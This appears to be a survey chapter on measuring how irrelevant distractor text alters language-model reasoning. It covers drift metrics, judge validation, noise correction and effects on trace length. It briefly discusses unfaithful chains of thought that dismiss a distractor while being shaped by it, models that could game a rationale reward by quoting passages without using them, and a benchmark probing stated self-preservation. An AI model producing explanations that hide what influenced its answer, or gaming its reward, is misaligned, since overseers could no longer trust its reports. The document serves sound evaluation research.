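Another approach is to have a second language model, called a judge, label every step, and then compare the labels instead of the words. *DRIFTLENS* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did this for 422 questions with no single right answer, such as how to handle a conflict with a neighbor. The distractors were irrelevant facts about the user, such as "I have a distinctive nose." The judge assigned each step to one of 11 kinds of value, such as preventing harm or respecting tradition.

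They compute two drift scores from the label sequences. If the clean rationale has *n* steps and the distracted one *m*, the simplest ingredient is normalized edit distance:

*d*_edit = (fewest labels to insert, delete or replace) / max(*n*, *m*)

The first score, dynamic time warping, replaces the top of that fraction with the fewest mismatches when steps are paired in order and one step may pair with several in a row. A model that repeats a step while re-checking it therefore pays no penalty. The second score averages *d*_edit with a comparison of how often each label occurs:

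*d*_freq = √( [½ KL(*h* ‖ *q*) + ½ KL(*h*′ ‖ *q*)] / log 2 )

Here *h* and *h*′ are the label frequencies in the two rationales, *q* is their average, and KL(*h* ‖ *q*) is the sum of *h* log(*h*/*q*) over the labels.

Suppose the labels for the pens problem are "find the total", "subtract the pens given away" and "subtract the age". The wrong rationale differs from the clean one in one of its two labels, so edit distance and time warping both give 0.50. The frequency term is 0.71, and the averaged score is about 0.60. The paraphrase scores 0 on all of these measures. But if the labels named only the operation, "multiply" or "subtract", the wrong rationale would also score 0.

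The choice of categories can also exaggerate a change. In one example from Fang and colleagues, the model is asked whether the user was wrong to ask a neighbor if her African children were adopted. When the user's profile also included "I describe myself as conventionally attractive," the model's verdict changed from yes to not necessarily. The judge changed all three labels, from respect for tradition to emotional connection, which is the largest possible drift. Yet both rationales describe the question as personal, sensitive and possibly intrusive.

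The judge also adds some noise to the score. When it labeled the same text twice, it gave the same label 91% of the time, so two identical rationales would show a drift of roughly 0.09. That is more than a third of the average time-warping score of 0.24 that Fang and colleagues report for one small model.

### Mentioning a distractor and using it

Most of the scores so far penalize a rationale for mentioning the distractor, even to dismiss it. If a model writes the clean rationale and adds "The sister's age does not matter," its Jaccard drift over all words is 0.43, slightly more than the 0.40 for the rationale that subtracts her age.

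A judge can avoid this by labeling whether each step uses, rejects or ignores the distractor. The score is then the fraction of steps labeled "use". Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote a similar rubric in *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models*. They rebuilt a version of GSM-NoOp by having GPT-4o add an irrelevant clause to each of 300 grade-school problems. GPT-4o then rated how far the clause had misled each reasoning step, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). They instructed it not to count a mention alone, and to give 0 to a step that explicitly rejects the clause or explains why it is irrelevant.

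The rubric makes the right distinction, but the judge received only the step and the added clause, without the problem. If Anna had given away 9 pens, "24 minus 9 is 15" would be correct, and the judge could not tell that the 9 did not come from the clause about the sister. A later step such as "so she has 15 left" would probably get a 0 because it doesn't refer to the clause, even though the number is still wrong. The judge needs to see the whole problem and the earlier steps. A numerical rating also gives a 0 both when the model rejects the distractor and when it ignores it, so a tester who wants to know whether the model considered the distractor needs three separate labels.

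Fang and colleagues gave human raters a rubric that handles the carried-over error better. Raters had to find the earliest step that would be different if the added fact were removed, and acknowledging or repeating the fact did not count as influence. In one of the rubric's examples, a rationale about access to beauty products is first influenced at its third step, which reasons that an attractive user may understand the social benefits of appearance. The first two steps would not change if the user's attractiveness were left out. In the pens problem, raters would choose the step that subtracts 9.

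The table compares the scores on the pens problem. The entailment and label scores are those a scoring model would give if it made no mistakes. Cosine distance is left out because its value depends on the embedding model.

| Score (0 means no drift) | Wrong rationale | Paraphrase | Clean rationale plus a dismissal of the age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard, all words | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| Jaccard, numbers only | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0 |
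| Entailment between claims | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Edit distance between step labels | 0.50 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Share of steps that use the distractor | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The share of steps that use the distractor comes closest to what a tester wants, but it leaves out other errors the distractor causes. If the extra sentence causes the model to write "24 minus 5 is 18", no step uses the age and the score is 0. A comparison with the clean rationale would reveal the error.

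When a program generated the problem, as in GSM-DC, Yang and colleagues' path accuracy identifies irrelevant quantities without a judge. For images, *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025) counts the attributes in a trace that belong to irrelevant objects, a method a later section covers.

A result can depend heavily on whether mentioning a cue is scored the same as using it. *Lie to Me* first searches each chain of thought for telltale keywords and counts any match as an acknowledgment of the cue. Only texts without a match go to three judges, who decide whether the reasoning depends on the cue or merely mentions it. Texts with a match are checked for this distinction only by a separate judge model, which rates every text as a cross-check. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compares a pipeline of this kind with a single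 judge, a Claude Sonnet model. For cues that appeal to someone's opinion, the pipeline rated 97.3% of the rationales faithful and the judge 53.9%. In 883 cases only the pipeline accepted the rationale, and in 2 cases only the judge did. The models and the texts were the same, so the gap of 43 points comes from the scoring.

### Checking a judge against people

A tester who relies on a judge has to show that people reading the same steps would give the same labels. The raw rate of agreement can mislead here, because most steps ignore the distractor. If 95% of them do, a judge that always answers "ignore" agrees with people 95% of the time and detects nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

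κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance from how often each rater uses each label. The lazy judge gets a kappa of 0, and perfect agreement gives 1.

*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) is a decent model for such a check, though its task is different. Two of its authors and a judge independently decided whether responses met 664 rubric items and which step was responsible. The judge matched the human decisions on 89.3% of the items (kappa 0.76). Identifying the responsible step was harder. When both sides named a step, they named the same one 80.7% of the time.

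The check in *DRIFTLENS* was weaker. One author reviewed 100 of the judge's labels and agreed with 95, but saw each label and judged whether it fit instead of choosing a label independently. People are more likely to accept a reasonable label than to come up with it themselves, particularly when the categories overlap.

Agreement among several judges, which *Lie to Me* relies on, is no substitute for human labels, because judges that read the same text can easily share the same mistake. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), three judge models from two model families sorted 300 reasoning traces into five categories. Any two of them agreed 77% to 82% of the time. But 82% of their labels fell into a single category, and a version of kappa for several raters, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.36. Their majority vote matched labels derived from the reasoning model's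 internal activity just 24% of the time. Some of the mismatch arises because the judges labeled whole traces while the internal method labeled single steps, and the internal labels may also be wrong.

To check a distance score, people can label pairs of rationales as "same reasoning" or "different reasoning", and the tester can then see how well the score separates the two groups. The sample should include many of the cases that are difficult with distractors: paraphrases, changes to a single number, and steps that mention the added material only to reject it.

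| Score | What it catches | What it misses | How to validate it with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | Changed words and numbers, cheaply and repeatably | Sameness of meaning; how much a single wrong number matters | Have readers sort pairs by reasoning, with many paraphrases among them |
| Cosine distance between embeddings | A new topic or approach | Small changes in numbers; some contradictions | Include pairs that differ in one number, and set the threshold from readers' judgments |
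| Entailment between claims | Conflicting conclusions and missing claims | Conflicts in bare arithmetic; the difference between contradicting and changing the subject | Have readers mark claim pairs as equivalent, conflicting or unrelated |
| Distance between step labels | New, missing or reordered kinds of step | Errors within a category | Have people label steps without seeing the judge's labels, and report kappa |
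| Share of steps that use the distractor | Irrelevant material entering the reasoning, with no penalty for rejecting it | Slips that leave no trace of the distractor in the text | Have people mark the earliest affected step, and oversample steps that mention the distractor |

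## How much would the explanation have changed without the distraction?

A language model usually words its rationale differently each time it answers the same question. It computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software running it picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. One run on the pens problem may begin with "4 times 6" and the next with "She starts with". Since each token depends on those before it, the rest of the two rationales will differ too.

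So if a tester runs the clean and distracted prompts once each and finds a drift of 0.30, some or all of it might have appeared without the sister. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) makes this objection to comparing single outputs. *Thought Branches* (2025) goes further, calling a single chain of thought "fundamentally inadequate" for interpreting a reasoning model, because the model could have written many others.

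Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, measured this variation by running everyday prompts 20 or 30 times each. At a temperature of 0.7, GPT-4o-mini's outputs for exact repeats of a prompt had an average word overlap (Jaccard similarity) of 0.52, which is a drift of 0.48. Rewording the prompts raised the drift only to 0.56. At temperature 0, where the software should always pick the most likely token, the drift was 0.11 for exact repeats and 0.37 for reworded prompts, so the effect of rewording was much easier to distinguish from the variation between repeats. The exact repeats still differed at temperature 0 probably because small rounding differences on the servers can change which token is picked when two are almost equally likely.

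These were requests for things like gardening advice and haiku, but the figures fit the earlier suspicion that ordinary variation explains most of the low overlap in *Catch Me If You Can*.

Newer models' answers also vary when a question is repeated, though less by a measure of meaning. Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026), in *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash on H5N1*, asked each model 15 questions about bird flu, 30 times each. Converted to cosine distance, the average difference between two answers to the same question was about 0.14 for GPT-5 and 0.06 for Gemini 3 Flash.

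They also found that GPT-5's answers were more similar across five rewordings of a question (0.962 on their similarity scale) than across repeats of one wording (0.932). This odd result probably arose because they averaged the 30 embeddings of each version before comparing versions, which removes most of the randomness. With a similar amount of variation between runs, two such averages for the same wording would have scored about 0.997, so 0.962 suggests that rewording did change the answers.

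### Steady averages and unsteady answers

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, measured how much irrelevant text changes a model's answers beyond this random variation. They wrote ten contexts, each with 10,000 tokens of pseudo-words such as "grfogdm" and "cfkywa", and put one before each question. The text has no meaning, so it can't contain a hint or a tempting number.

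Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on up to 500 questions from each of four sets: MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions) and SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions). Each model answered every question 20 times without a context and twice with each of the ten contexts, for 20 answers per condition. The prompt asked for an answer with a brief explanation. They turned reasoning off where they could and used the lowest reasoning setting for the two models that always reason.

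For each question *i*, let Δ*ᵢ* be the model's accuracy with the contexts minus its accuracy without them. Over *N* questions,

instability = (1/*N*) Σ |Δ*ᵢ*|

worst-tail degradation = −(average Δ*ᵢ* over the 10% of questions with the lowest Δ*ᵢ*)

Suppose a model's accuracy rises from 60% to 90% on one question and falls from 80% to 50% on another. The average change is zero, but instability is 30%.

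Random variation pushes both measures above zero even if the contexts have no effect. When a model has an even chance of getting a question right, two sets of 20 answers will differ in accuracy by about 12.5 percentage points on average. Taking absolute values prevents these differences from canceling, and choosing the worst tenth selects the questions where chance differences are largest. To estimate this effect, Zhang and colleagues used a bootstrap, which creates new samples by drawing repeatedly from existing ones. From the 20 no-context answers to each question, they drew one simulated baseline and ten simulated context groups, then computed both measures. They repeated this 1,000 times and subtracted the average, called the noise floor, from the observed figures.

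| gpt-5.5 on | Average change in accuracy (points) | Instability: observed − floor = corrected (%) | Worst-tail degradation: observed − floor = corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | +0.3 | 4.6 − 2.2 = 2.4 | 20.6 − 10.6 = 10.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | +0.6 | 9.5 − 4.6 = 4.9 | 28.9 − 16.8 = 12.2 (rounded inputs) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.0 | 4.2 − 2.8 = 1.4 | 16.9 − 12.6 = 4.3 |
| SimpleQA Verified | −0.9 | 6.1 − 3.7 = 2.4 | 26.2 − 15.2 = 11.0 |

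OpenAI's gpt-5.5 was the most consistently stable of the models tested without reasoning, but noise still accounted for about half to three quarters of the measured change in its explanations. Without correcting for that noise, a tester would have reported at least twice the real effect in most of these cases.

Average accuracy changed by 2.1 points or less in 27 of the 32 combinations of model and question set, while accuracy on individual questions both rose and fell. The highest instability was 13.6%, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on GPQA Diamond. That model's average accuracy rose by 8.5 points there, so much of the change was an improvement that an ordinary accuracy score would have shown. The highest worst-tail degradation was 53.2%, for Mistral Large 3 on the same set, where its average accuracy fell by only 3 points.

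These losses are unlikely to come from picking unlucky questions. In a second estimate, Zhang and colleagues used half of the answers to choose the worst questions and the other half to measure the loss. The loss was 12.0% for gpt-5.5 on MMLU-Pro and 61.7% for Mistral Large 3 on GPQA Diamond, both slightly higher than the corrected figures.

The affected questions differed from model to model. The average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00 on both MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA Verified. Noise can hide a correlation, but on MMLU-Pro a true correlation of 0.30 would still have appeared as at least 0.22. A tester therefore can't use one model to find the questions on which another will be unstable. The model's own uncertainty helps a little. Questions that it answered inconsistently without a context tended to change more, but this inconsistency didn't predict whether the change would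 be an improvement.

Letting the models reason reduced both instability and worst-tail degradation. When gpt-4.1 had to think step by step on MMLU-Pro, its instability fell from 4.3% to 1.3% and its worst-tail degradation from 19.7% to 6.4%. For gpt-5.4, going from no reasoning to low effort sharply reduced both measures, but going from medium to high effort did not reduce worst-tail degradation further. At high effort, gpt-5.4's calculation errors mostly disappeared, but it still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule. The largest figures in the study come from models answering without much written reasoning, so they probably overstate the instability of a model that writes a full trace first.

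Zhang and colleagues scored only whether answers were right, but one of their examples shows why the explanations matter too. They asked gpt-5.4 for 22 / 2 + 9, which is 20. Both printed responses begin by choosing option A and giving the number 19. Without a context, the model then works out 11 + 9 = 20 and corrects its choice. With a context, it writes 11 + 9 = 19 and keeps the wrong answer. The model seems to have fitted the second explanation to the answer it had already given. This is only one pair of responses, though, and another run without the context might have produced the same mistake.

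### Subtracting the noise from a drift score

The same correction works for text. A tester runs the clean prompt and the distracted prompt many times each and computes three averages with whichever distance measure suits the task. *D*(clean, distracted) is the average distance between a clean rationale and a distracted one. *D*(clean, clean) and *D*(distracted, distracted) are the average distances between different runs of the same prompt, and they are the noise floors of the two conditions. Excess drift is what remains:

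excess drift = *D*(clean, distracted) − ½ [*D*(clean, clean) + *D*(distracted, distracted)]

Suppose 20 runs of each version of the pens problem give an average distance between rationales of 0.30 across the two versions, 0.24 within the clean runs and 0.28 within the distracted runs. The mean of the two within-condition averages is 0.26, so the excess drift is 0.30 − 0.26 = 0.04, and about 87% of the apparent drift was ordinary variation. Subtracting only the clean average would give 0.06, which is too high because it ignores the greater variation among the distracted runs. The within-condition averages must leave out the comparison of each rationale with itself, because that distance is always zero and would make them too low.

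With cosine distance, "excess drift" (not a standard term) is exactly half of the squared maximum mean discrepancy, a well-known statistical measure of how far apart two samples are. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives the formula and credits it to a 2012 paper by Gretton and colleagues. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) applies the same measure to text from language models to check which model a company is really serving. It compares only outputs written for the same prompt. A distraction test should do the same, because rationales for different problems naturally differ.

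Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, came closest to a distraction test. They sampled 30 answers to each question alone and 30 with a neutral sentence in front, such as one about tourists at an ancient castle before a problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace. They then measured the discrepancy between the two sets. On SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, a correct answer had about a 92% chance of being more stable by this measure than a wrong one, compared with 86% when they used only agreement between repeated runs of the original prompt. On high-school statistics questions, the two methods differed much less, at 60% and 58%. They compared answers and not chains of thought, so these figures don't show how much the reasoning changed.

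Excess drift can miss some real changes because, with cosine distance, it measures only how far the *average* embedding has moved. If a distractor made the rationales much more scattered without moving their average, the excess would be zero. A tester should therefore report the two noise floors as well. In the example above, the rise in the noise floor from 0.24 to 0.28 suggests that the sister's age made the rationales less consistent, which may be as interesting as the excess drift of 0.04.

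### Could an excess of 0.04 be luck?

A permutation test checks whether random variation could easily have produced an excess this large. If the distractor had no effect, the labels "clean" and "distracted" would be arbitrary, so shuffling them would not systematically change the excess. The test has four steps.

1. Compute the excess drift from the 20 clean and 20 distracted rationales.
2. Put all 40 rationales together and randomly label 20 of them "clean" and 20 "distracted".
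3. Compute the excess drift again with the new labels, and repeat the shuffle *B* times, for example 999.
4. Count the shuffles whose excess is at least as large as the real one. The p-value is (1 + that count) / (1 + *B*).

If 19 of 999 shuffles reach 0.04, the p-value is 20/1,000, or 0.02, so a distractor with no effect would produce an excess at least this large about 2% of the time. The tester has to shuffle the rationales, not the distances between them. As Rauba and colleagues point out, the distances are correlated because each rationale appears in many of them.

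The test needs enough runs to reach a low p-value. With three rationales per condition, the p-value cannot fall below 0.10, because there are only 20 ways to assign the labels and swapping all the labels gives the same excess. Wu and colleagues found that their estimates settled after about 20 samples per question. That is a reasonable starting point, but long reasoning traces may need more.

Without a significance test, the size of a difference isn't enough to show that a distractor had an effect. Rauba and colleagues gave GPT-4 a health question and told it to act in various roles. They measured how far the similarities between original and altered responses departed from those among the original responses, on a scale where 0 means no difference. Telling it to act as a doctor gave 0.22, which might look like a real effect but was not statistically significant. Telling it to act as a comedian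 gave 0.32, which was significant. Testing many distractors also produces false alarms, so Rauba and colleagues suggest dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 20 distractors, the usual threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.0025.

### Separating the distractor from the extra text

A significant excess still doesn't prove that the irrelevant fact affected the reasoning. Any added sentence makes the prompt longer, and the model may repeat some of the sentence's words. A third condition with neutral text of the same length helps separate these effects. In the pens problem, "Her sister is at home today" could replace "Her sister is 9 years old". Both sentences have six words and mention the sister, but the replacement contains no number to subtract.

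The tester should then compare the distracted runs directly with the neutral ones. Computing the excess of each over the clean prompt and subtracting can give a badly wrong answer. If the distracted excess is 0.04 and the neutral excess is 0.03, subtraction gives 0.01, but the excess between the distracted and neutral rationales could be anything from almost 0 to about 0.14, depending on whether the two sentences moved the text in the same direction.

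In a related experiment, *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses such a control, comparing a reminder meant to prevent a reasoning error with a placeholder reminder of about the same length. Both changed the model's internal activity related to structure and instructions, but only the real reminder substantially increased activity related to analysis and causal reasoning. Without the placeholder, researchers could easily have attributed all of these changes to the reminder's content.

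Matching the neutral text's length to the distractor's takes some care. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) describes replacing a model's earlier replies in a conversation with neutral text, repeated until it had as many words as the original. The token counts still did not match exactly, and models process text as tokens. For a one-sentence distractor, it is easy to count the tokens and choose a neutral sentence with the same number.

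Meaningless or neutral text can also have effects. In *Score × Decoder* (2026), filling space with a countdown from 10 to 1 improved one model's ability to check answers, while filling it with dots did little. The paper attributes this to countdowns being familiar from the training data. Zhang and colleagues found measurable instability with only ten tokens of pseudo-words, about the length of one short sentence. They also tested webpages, random tokens and unrelated questions, and found that the MMLU-Pro questions affected by each kind of text only partly overlapped (an average correlation of 0.37).

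This makes neutrality hard to verify. Wu and colleagues checked their added sentences by comparing the number of correct answers with and without them, and the differences centered near zero for all 26 models. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove each sentence is neutral. The pseudo-words would have passed a similar check for most models, since they left average accuracy almost unchanged but changed results on individual questions substantially. A tester should therefore use several neutral sentences per problem, run each one repeatedly, and see whether the distractor changes the rationale more than the neutral sentences do.

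## Why does irrelevant text make some reasoning longer and some shorter?

Added text can change how long a model reasons without changing its answer or any fact in its rationale. Testers measure this by comparing the reasoning traces for the clean and distracted prompts, counting either the tokens in each trace or how often it re-checks its work. In studies from 2025 and 2026, traces grew when the added text was a puzzle or a document that resembled the question, but a long passage of Shakespeare shortened some traces by more than half.

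### Puzzles inside a counting question

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked models to count two things, so the answer was always 2. A prompt might begin with an apple and an orange and end by asking how many fruits there are. The researchers put one to five distractors in between, either statements full of numbers and probabilities or snippets of Python code. They wrote 2,500 questions with each kind.

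To test whether accuracy falls as a model reasons for longer, they sampled five answers to each question, ranked them from shortest to longest, and calculated accuracy separately for each rank. Each rank includes one answer to every question, so question difficulty is the same across ranks. Comparing long and short traces from different questions would be misleading, because hard questions tend to produce both longer traces and more mistakes. In a second setup, the prompt requested a particular amount of reasoning, which was the same for every question.

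When DeepSeek R1 chose the length of its own answers to questions with five number puzzles, its accuracy fell from about 70% for the shortest answers to 30% for the longest. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%, while OpenAI's o3 stayed close to perfect. Reasoning traces also grew longer as the researchers added distractors, although the question remained trivial.

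Ranking answers by length controls for difficulty, but it doesn't show that length causes the errors. A run that goes wrong early may continue for longer because the model is already confused. This may have happened with R1, whose accuracy didn't fall in the same way when the prompt set the amount of reasoning. Claude Opus 4 got worse in both setups, so the extra reasoning itself probably did some harm. The prompt in the second setup told models, in capital letters, to use all of their thinking tokens, which is an unusual instruction for a simple counting task. But the Claude models also lost accuracy with a milder prompt that said they didn't have to use them all.

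The model families failed in different ways. The number puzzles misled the Claude models most consistently. Two open models, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B, became more accurate when the prompt requested more reasoning, but when it requested no particular length, their longer answers were less accurate. OpenAI's models mostly handled the puzzles well and had more trouble with trivial questions that looked like famous problems. One such question mentions a 50.7% chance that two people in a room share a birthday, but the task is only to say how many rooms there are. When the prompt requested a reasoning length, o3 did better on such questions if they contained more distractors, apparently because the extra text hid the resemblance to the birthday paradox.

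All of these models date from 2025 or earlier and are well behind today's best. More recent work also suggests that reasoning gives limited protection against irrelevant text. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) found that a red herring in a graduate economics exam lowered accuracy as much for models that reason by default as for models with no reasoning mode. Reasoning models wrote about 5.2 times as many tokens as ordinary models on the Bangla word problems of Al Nazi and colleagues, but distractors still lowered their accuracy.

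In the traces that Gema and colleagues examined, the reasoning would start with the irrelevant details, move to the simple answer as a possibility, then return to the details and end with the wrong number. These rationales may be poor arguments, but they seem to show the distractor's influence fairly openly.

### Distractors that resemble the question

*Lost in the Noise* tested a wider range of tasks with a benchmark called NoisyBench. Its 11 datasets cover answering questions from documents, reasoning, using tools, and alignment (such as social bias and stated self-preservation). Each of its four settings has 2,766 examples. One setting is clean, and the others add random documents, random chat histories, or "hard negatives", which are texts that look relevant but don't help answer the question. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote most of the hard negatives, and the researchers then removed any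 that changed the correct answer or gave it away.

The paper's abstract reports a performance drop of up to 80% in state-of-the-art models. That figure comes from a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, whose average score fell from 32.4 to 6.3 with hard negatives. The average is a harmonic mean, which for 11 scores is

11 / (1/*s*₁ + 1/*s*₂ + … + 1/*s*₁₁)

A score near zero has a large reciprocal, so it can determine the average almost alone. On a shop customer-service test, this model scored 10.2 without distractors and 0.8 with hard negatives. That score contributes 1/0.8 = 1.25 of the denominator's total of 1.74. If this score had stayed at 10.2 and the other ten had fallen as they did, the average would have dropped by about 43%.

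An ordinary mean of the same 11 scores falls from 48.5 to 26.8, or 45%. This is still a large loss, but the 80% figure reflects the choice of average more than the overall harm from distractors. For the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, the reported fall of 38% becomes 29% with an ordinary mean.

The finding that reasoning gets longer as distractors become more similar to the question also comes from this benchmark. The researchers measured similarity with embeddings, sorted the question-distractor pairs into five groups by similarity, and compared the average number of reasoning tokens in each group.

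The comparison is only among distracted prompts, so it doesn't establish that even the most similar distractors made traces longer than they would have been on a clean prompt. It also combines all three kinds of distractor. The random material was probably both less similar to the question and much longer, since the researchers drew 100 documents or 20 chats for each question. If long unrelated text shortens reasoning, the least similar group would have shorter traces even if similarity had no effect. The paper also reports a weak negative correlation between distractor length and output length. The researchers reasonably cite this as evidence that longer inputs don't cause longer reasoning, but longer inputs could still shorten it.

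### Rewarding a model for finding the useful text

The same paper tried to reduce distraction by changing the training reward. If only correct final answers are rewarded, a model that ignored the distractor gets the same reward as one that was misled by it and guessed correctly. The researchers therefore added a second reward, the Rationale-Aware Reward. During its reasoning, the model had to copy or paraphrase the helpful information and put it between two tags. A judge model compared this text with a reference passage and gave a reward if they matched. For training questions without a reference passage, the researchers had a language model write useful hints that did not give the answer.

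The share of distracted chains of thought fell steadily during this training, and final accuracy was higher than with the answer reward alone. With hard negatives, the average score of the small model Qwen3-4B was 24.6 before training, 31.5 after training with the answer reward, and 33.4 with both rewards, so most of the improvement came from the answer reward. The paper reports a larger gain with random documents, from 38.1 with the answer reward to 55.5 with both, but the 55.5 seems to be an error, because the 11 scores in that row have a harmonic mean of 44.6.

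The result is encouraging but limited evidence of faithfulness. The reward applies to what the model writes between the tags, so a model could learn to quote the right passage without relying on it. The rise in accuracy suggests that finding the passage helped at least sometimes, but it doesn't show how often the answers depended on the quoted text.

### Shakespeare before an olympiad problem

Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, used distractors that should be easy to tell apart from the problem. They put 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, labeled as old data, before each of 400 olympiad-level mathematics questions. All five models they tested wrote shorter traces and scored lower.

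| Model | Reasoning tokens, clean | Reasoning tokens, with Shakespeare | Change | Accuracy, clean (%) | Accuracy, with Shakespeare (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28,771 | 16,415 | −43% | 74.5 | 67.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9,240 | 6,252 | −32% | 72.7 | 67.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 24,180 | 11,876 | −51% | 73.8 | 64.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 23,090 | 19,879 | −14% | 82.8 | 80.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 29,615 | 23,380 | −21% | 74.8 | 70.8 |

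With 400 questions, chance could explain Gemini's 2.5-point loss of accuracy, but it is unlikely to explain gpt-oss-120b's loss of almost 10 points. The shortening of the reasoning is much more certain than the loss of accuracy. When the researchers ran 30 of the problems 50 times each, accuracy fell mostly on the medium and hard ones.

The largest reduction in the study, 74%, occurred when Gemini answered GPQA Diamond science questions in a conversation that already contained one unrelated problem and its solution. It wrote an average of 3,334 reasoning tokens, down from 12,927 when it saw a question alone. Accuracy barely changed, from 89.6% to 88.7%, so much of the missing reasoning may have been unnecessary. The largest reduction with Shakespeare text was 66%, for gpt-oss-120b on the same questions, and its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 57.6%.

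Shorter traces could mean that the models found their answers faster or that they checked them less. To test this, Rodionov and colleagues located the first candidate answer in each trace on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. With the clean prompt, Qwen3-32B's first answer appeared after 797 tokens on average, and the full trace averaged 3,421 tokens. With Shakespeare added to the prompt, those averages fell to 698 and 2,375. The part before the first answer shrank by 12%, and the part after it by 36%. The part after the first answer therefore accounted for about 91% of the total reduction (947 of 1,046 tokens). For Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma, it accounted for about 97%.

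### Does the added text itself cause the model to stop?

Some traces may contain less checking because their reasoning left less to check. Rodionov and colleagues tested this by keeping the reasoning fixed and changing only the prompt. They took traces that Qwen3-32B had written with added context, removed the last 64 tokens of each, and had the model write 64 new ones, both with the clean prompt and with different amounts of Shakespeare in front of it. They counted how many continuations ended the reasoning and how many contained words that often introduce a check or a doubt.

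| Share of continuations | Clean prompt | 128 tokens added | 16,000 tokens added |
|---|---|---|---|
| That end the reasoning | 21% | 26% | 46% |
| With "wait" | 11% | 10% | 5% |
| With "alternatively" | 17% | 11% | 5% |
| With "but" | 46% | 38% | 20% |
| With "maybe" | 23% | 17% | 9% |

The model continued the same traces each time, so the difference between 21% and 46% must come from the text in the prompt. In one example, the trace ends just after the step showing that 196 has nine divisors. The model then proposes checking once more if the prompt is clean, but goes straight to the final answer if the prompt contains 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare.

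The effect was weaker in the other two models. For traces written with Shakespeare present, Qwen3.5-27B ended 11.0% of its continuations when the plays were present and 3.1% when they were absent. Gemma ended 16.1% in both cases, although an earlier exchange in the conversation raised this to 32.9%. Rodionov and colleagues describe this as the same trend, but Gemma's Shakespeare result does not support the idea that the plays made it stop sooner.

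The added text also made Qwen3-32B report more confidence in the same unfinished reasoning. For traces written with Shakespeare in the prompt, the model chose the highest of ten verbal confidence levels 41.2% of the time when the plays were removed and 85.4% when 16,000 tokens of them were present. With a numerical scale, it chose the highest score 82.1% of the time without the plays and 90.2% with them. Confidence rose on both scales, but the size of the increase depended heavily on which scale the model used.

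If missing checks caused the loss of accuracy, asking for another check should restore it. The researchers added a sentence to the end of the olympiad traces generated with Shakespeare's plays in the prompt, telling the model to check everything again. Gemma's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 71.8% when they also removed the plays at that point, close to its 72.7% on clean prompts, but only to 68.3% when they left the plays in. Qwen3.5-27B recovered much less, reaching 69.3% without the plays and 68.5% with them, compared with 74.5% on clean prompts. One late check may not be enough to repair a trace that went wrong early.

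### A trace can dismiss a text that affects it

The Qwen3-32B traces rarely mentioned Shakespeare, and then only briefly. One trace includes a question about whether the problem comes from *Coriolanus* and a remark that the play is only old data, then returns to the mathematics. Rodionov and colleagues read the traces and found no sign that the content of the plays had entered the reasoning or that the model had misunderstood the task.

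This makes it hard to judge whether the traces are faithful. A dismissal such as "this is unrelated to the geometry problem" is true of the mathematics, and the solution may accurately describe how the model got its answer. But the trace gives no indication that the plays changed the reasoning, so a reader would probably conclude that they had no effect. The resampling test shows that their presence can make the model less likely to check its work again.

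Zaman and Srivastava's distinction between incomplete and unfaithful explanations applies here. People explaining an answer don't usually list the checks they skipped, and a trace can omit them too without including a false reason. Still, a reader who uses the trace to judge how carefully the model worked would miss important information.

Explanation drift scores can also miss this kind of change. Suppose the clean trace for the pens problem contains a calculation that 19 pens are left, followed by two recounts using different methods. The distracted trace contains the same calculation and a statement that the sister's age doesn't matter, but no recounts. No step uses the age, so the share of steps that use the distractor is zero. A comparison of all the claims would detect the missing recounts but wouldn't distinguish them from other missing statements. To measure checking, a tester needs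 a separate count, such as the number of tokens after the first candidate answer or the number of steps that re-examine an earlier one. These counts also vary between runs, so they need the same noise correction as a drift score.

Length alone is a poor measure of how good the reasoning is. Rodionov and colleagues trained a small open model, Olmo 3 7B, on examples with irrelevant text so that it would stop shortening its traces. Afterwards, its traces on MATH-500 were almost as long with Shakespeare text added (2,806 tokens) as without it (2,869). But the training did little to close the gap in accuracy. Adding Shakespeare lowered accuracy from 94.5% to 91.4% before the training and from 96.1% to 93.8% after it. After a long series of unrelated exchanges, the trained model's accuracy fell to 89.8%, though its traces kept most of their length.

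### Similarity to the question

The results may differ because text resembling the question lengthens reasoning, while unrelated text shortens it. Some evidence supports this explanation. When Gema and colleagues replaced their number puzzles with remarks about philosophy or cognitive biases, accuracy fell by no more than about two points. These distractors were evidently easier to ignore, but their Python snippets also had little to do with fruit and still misled Claude Opus 4.

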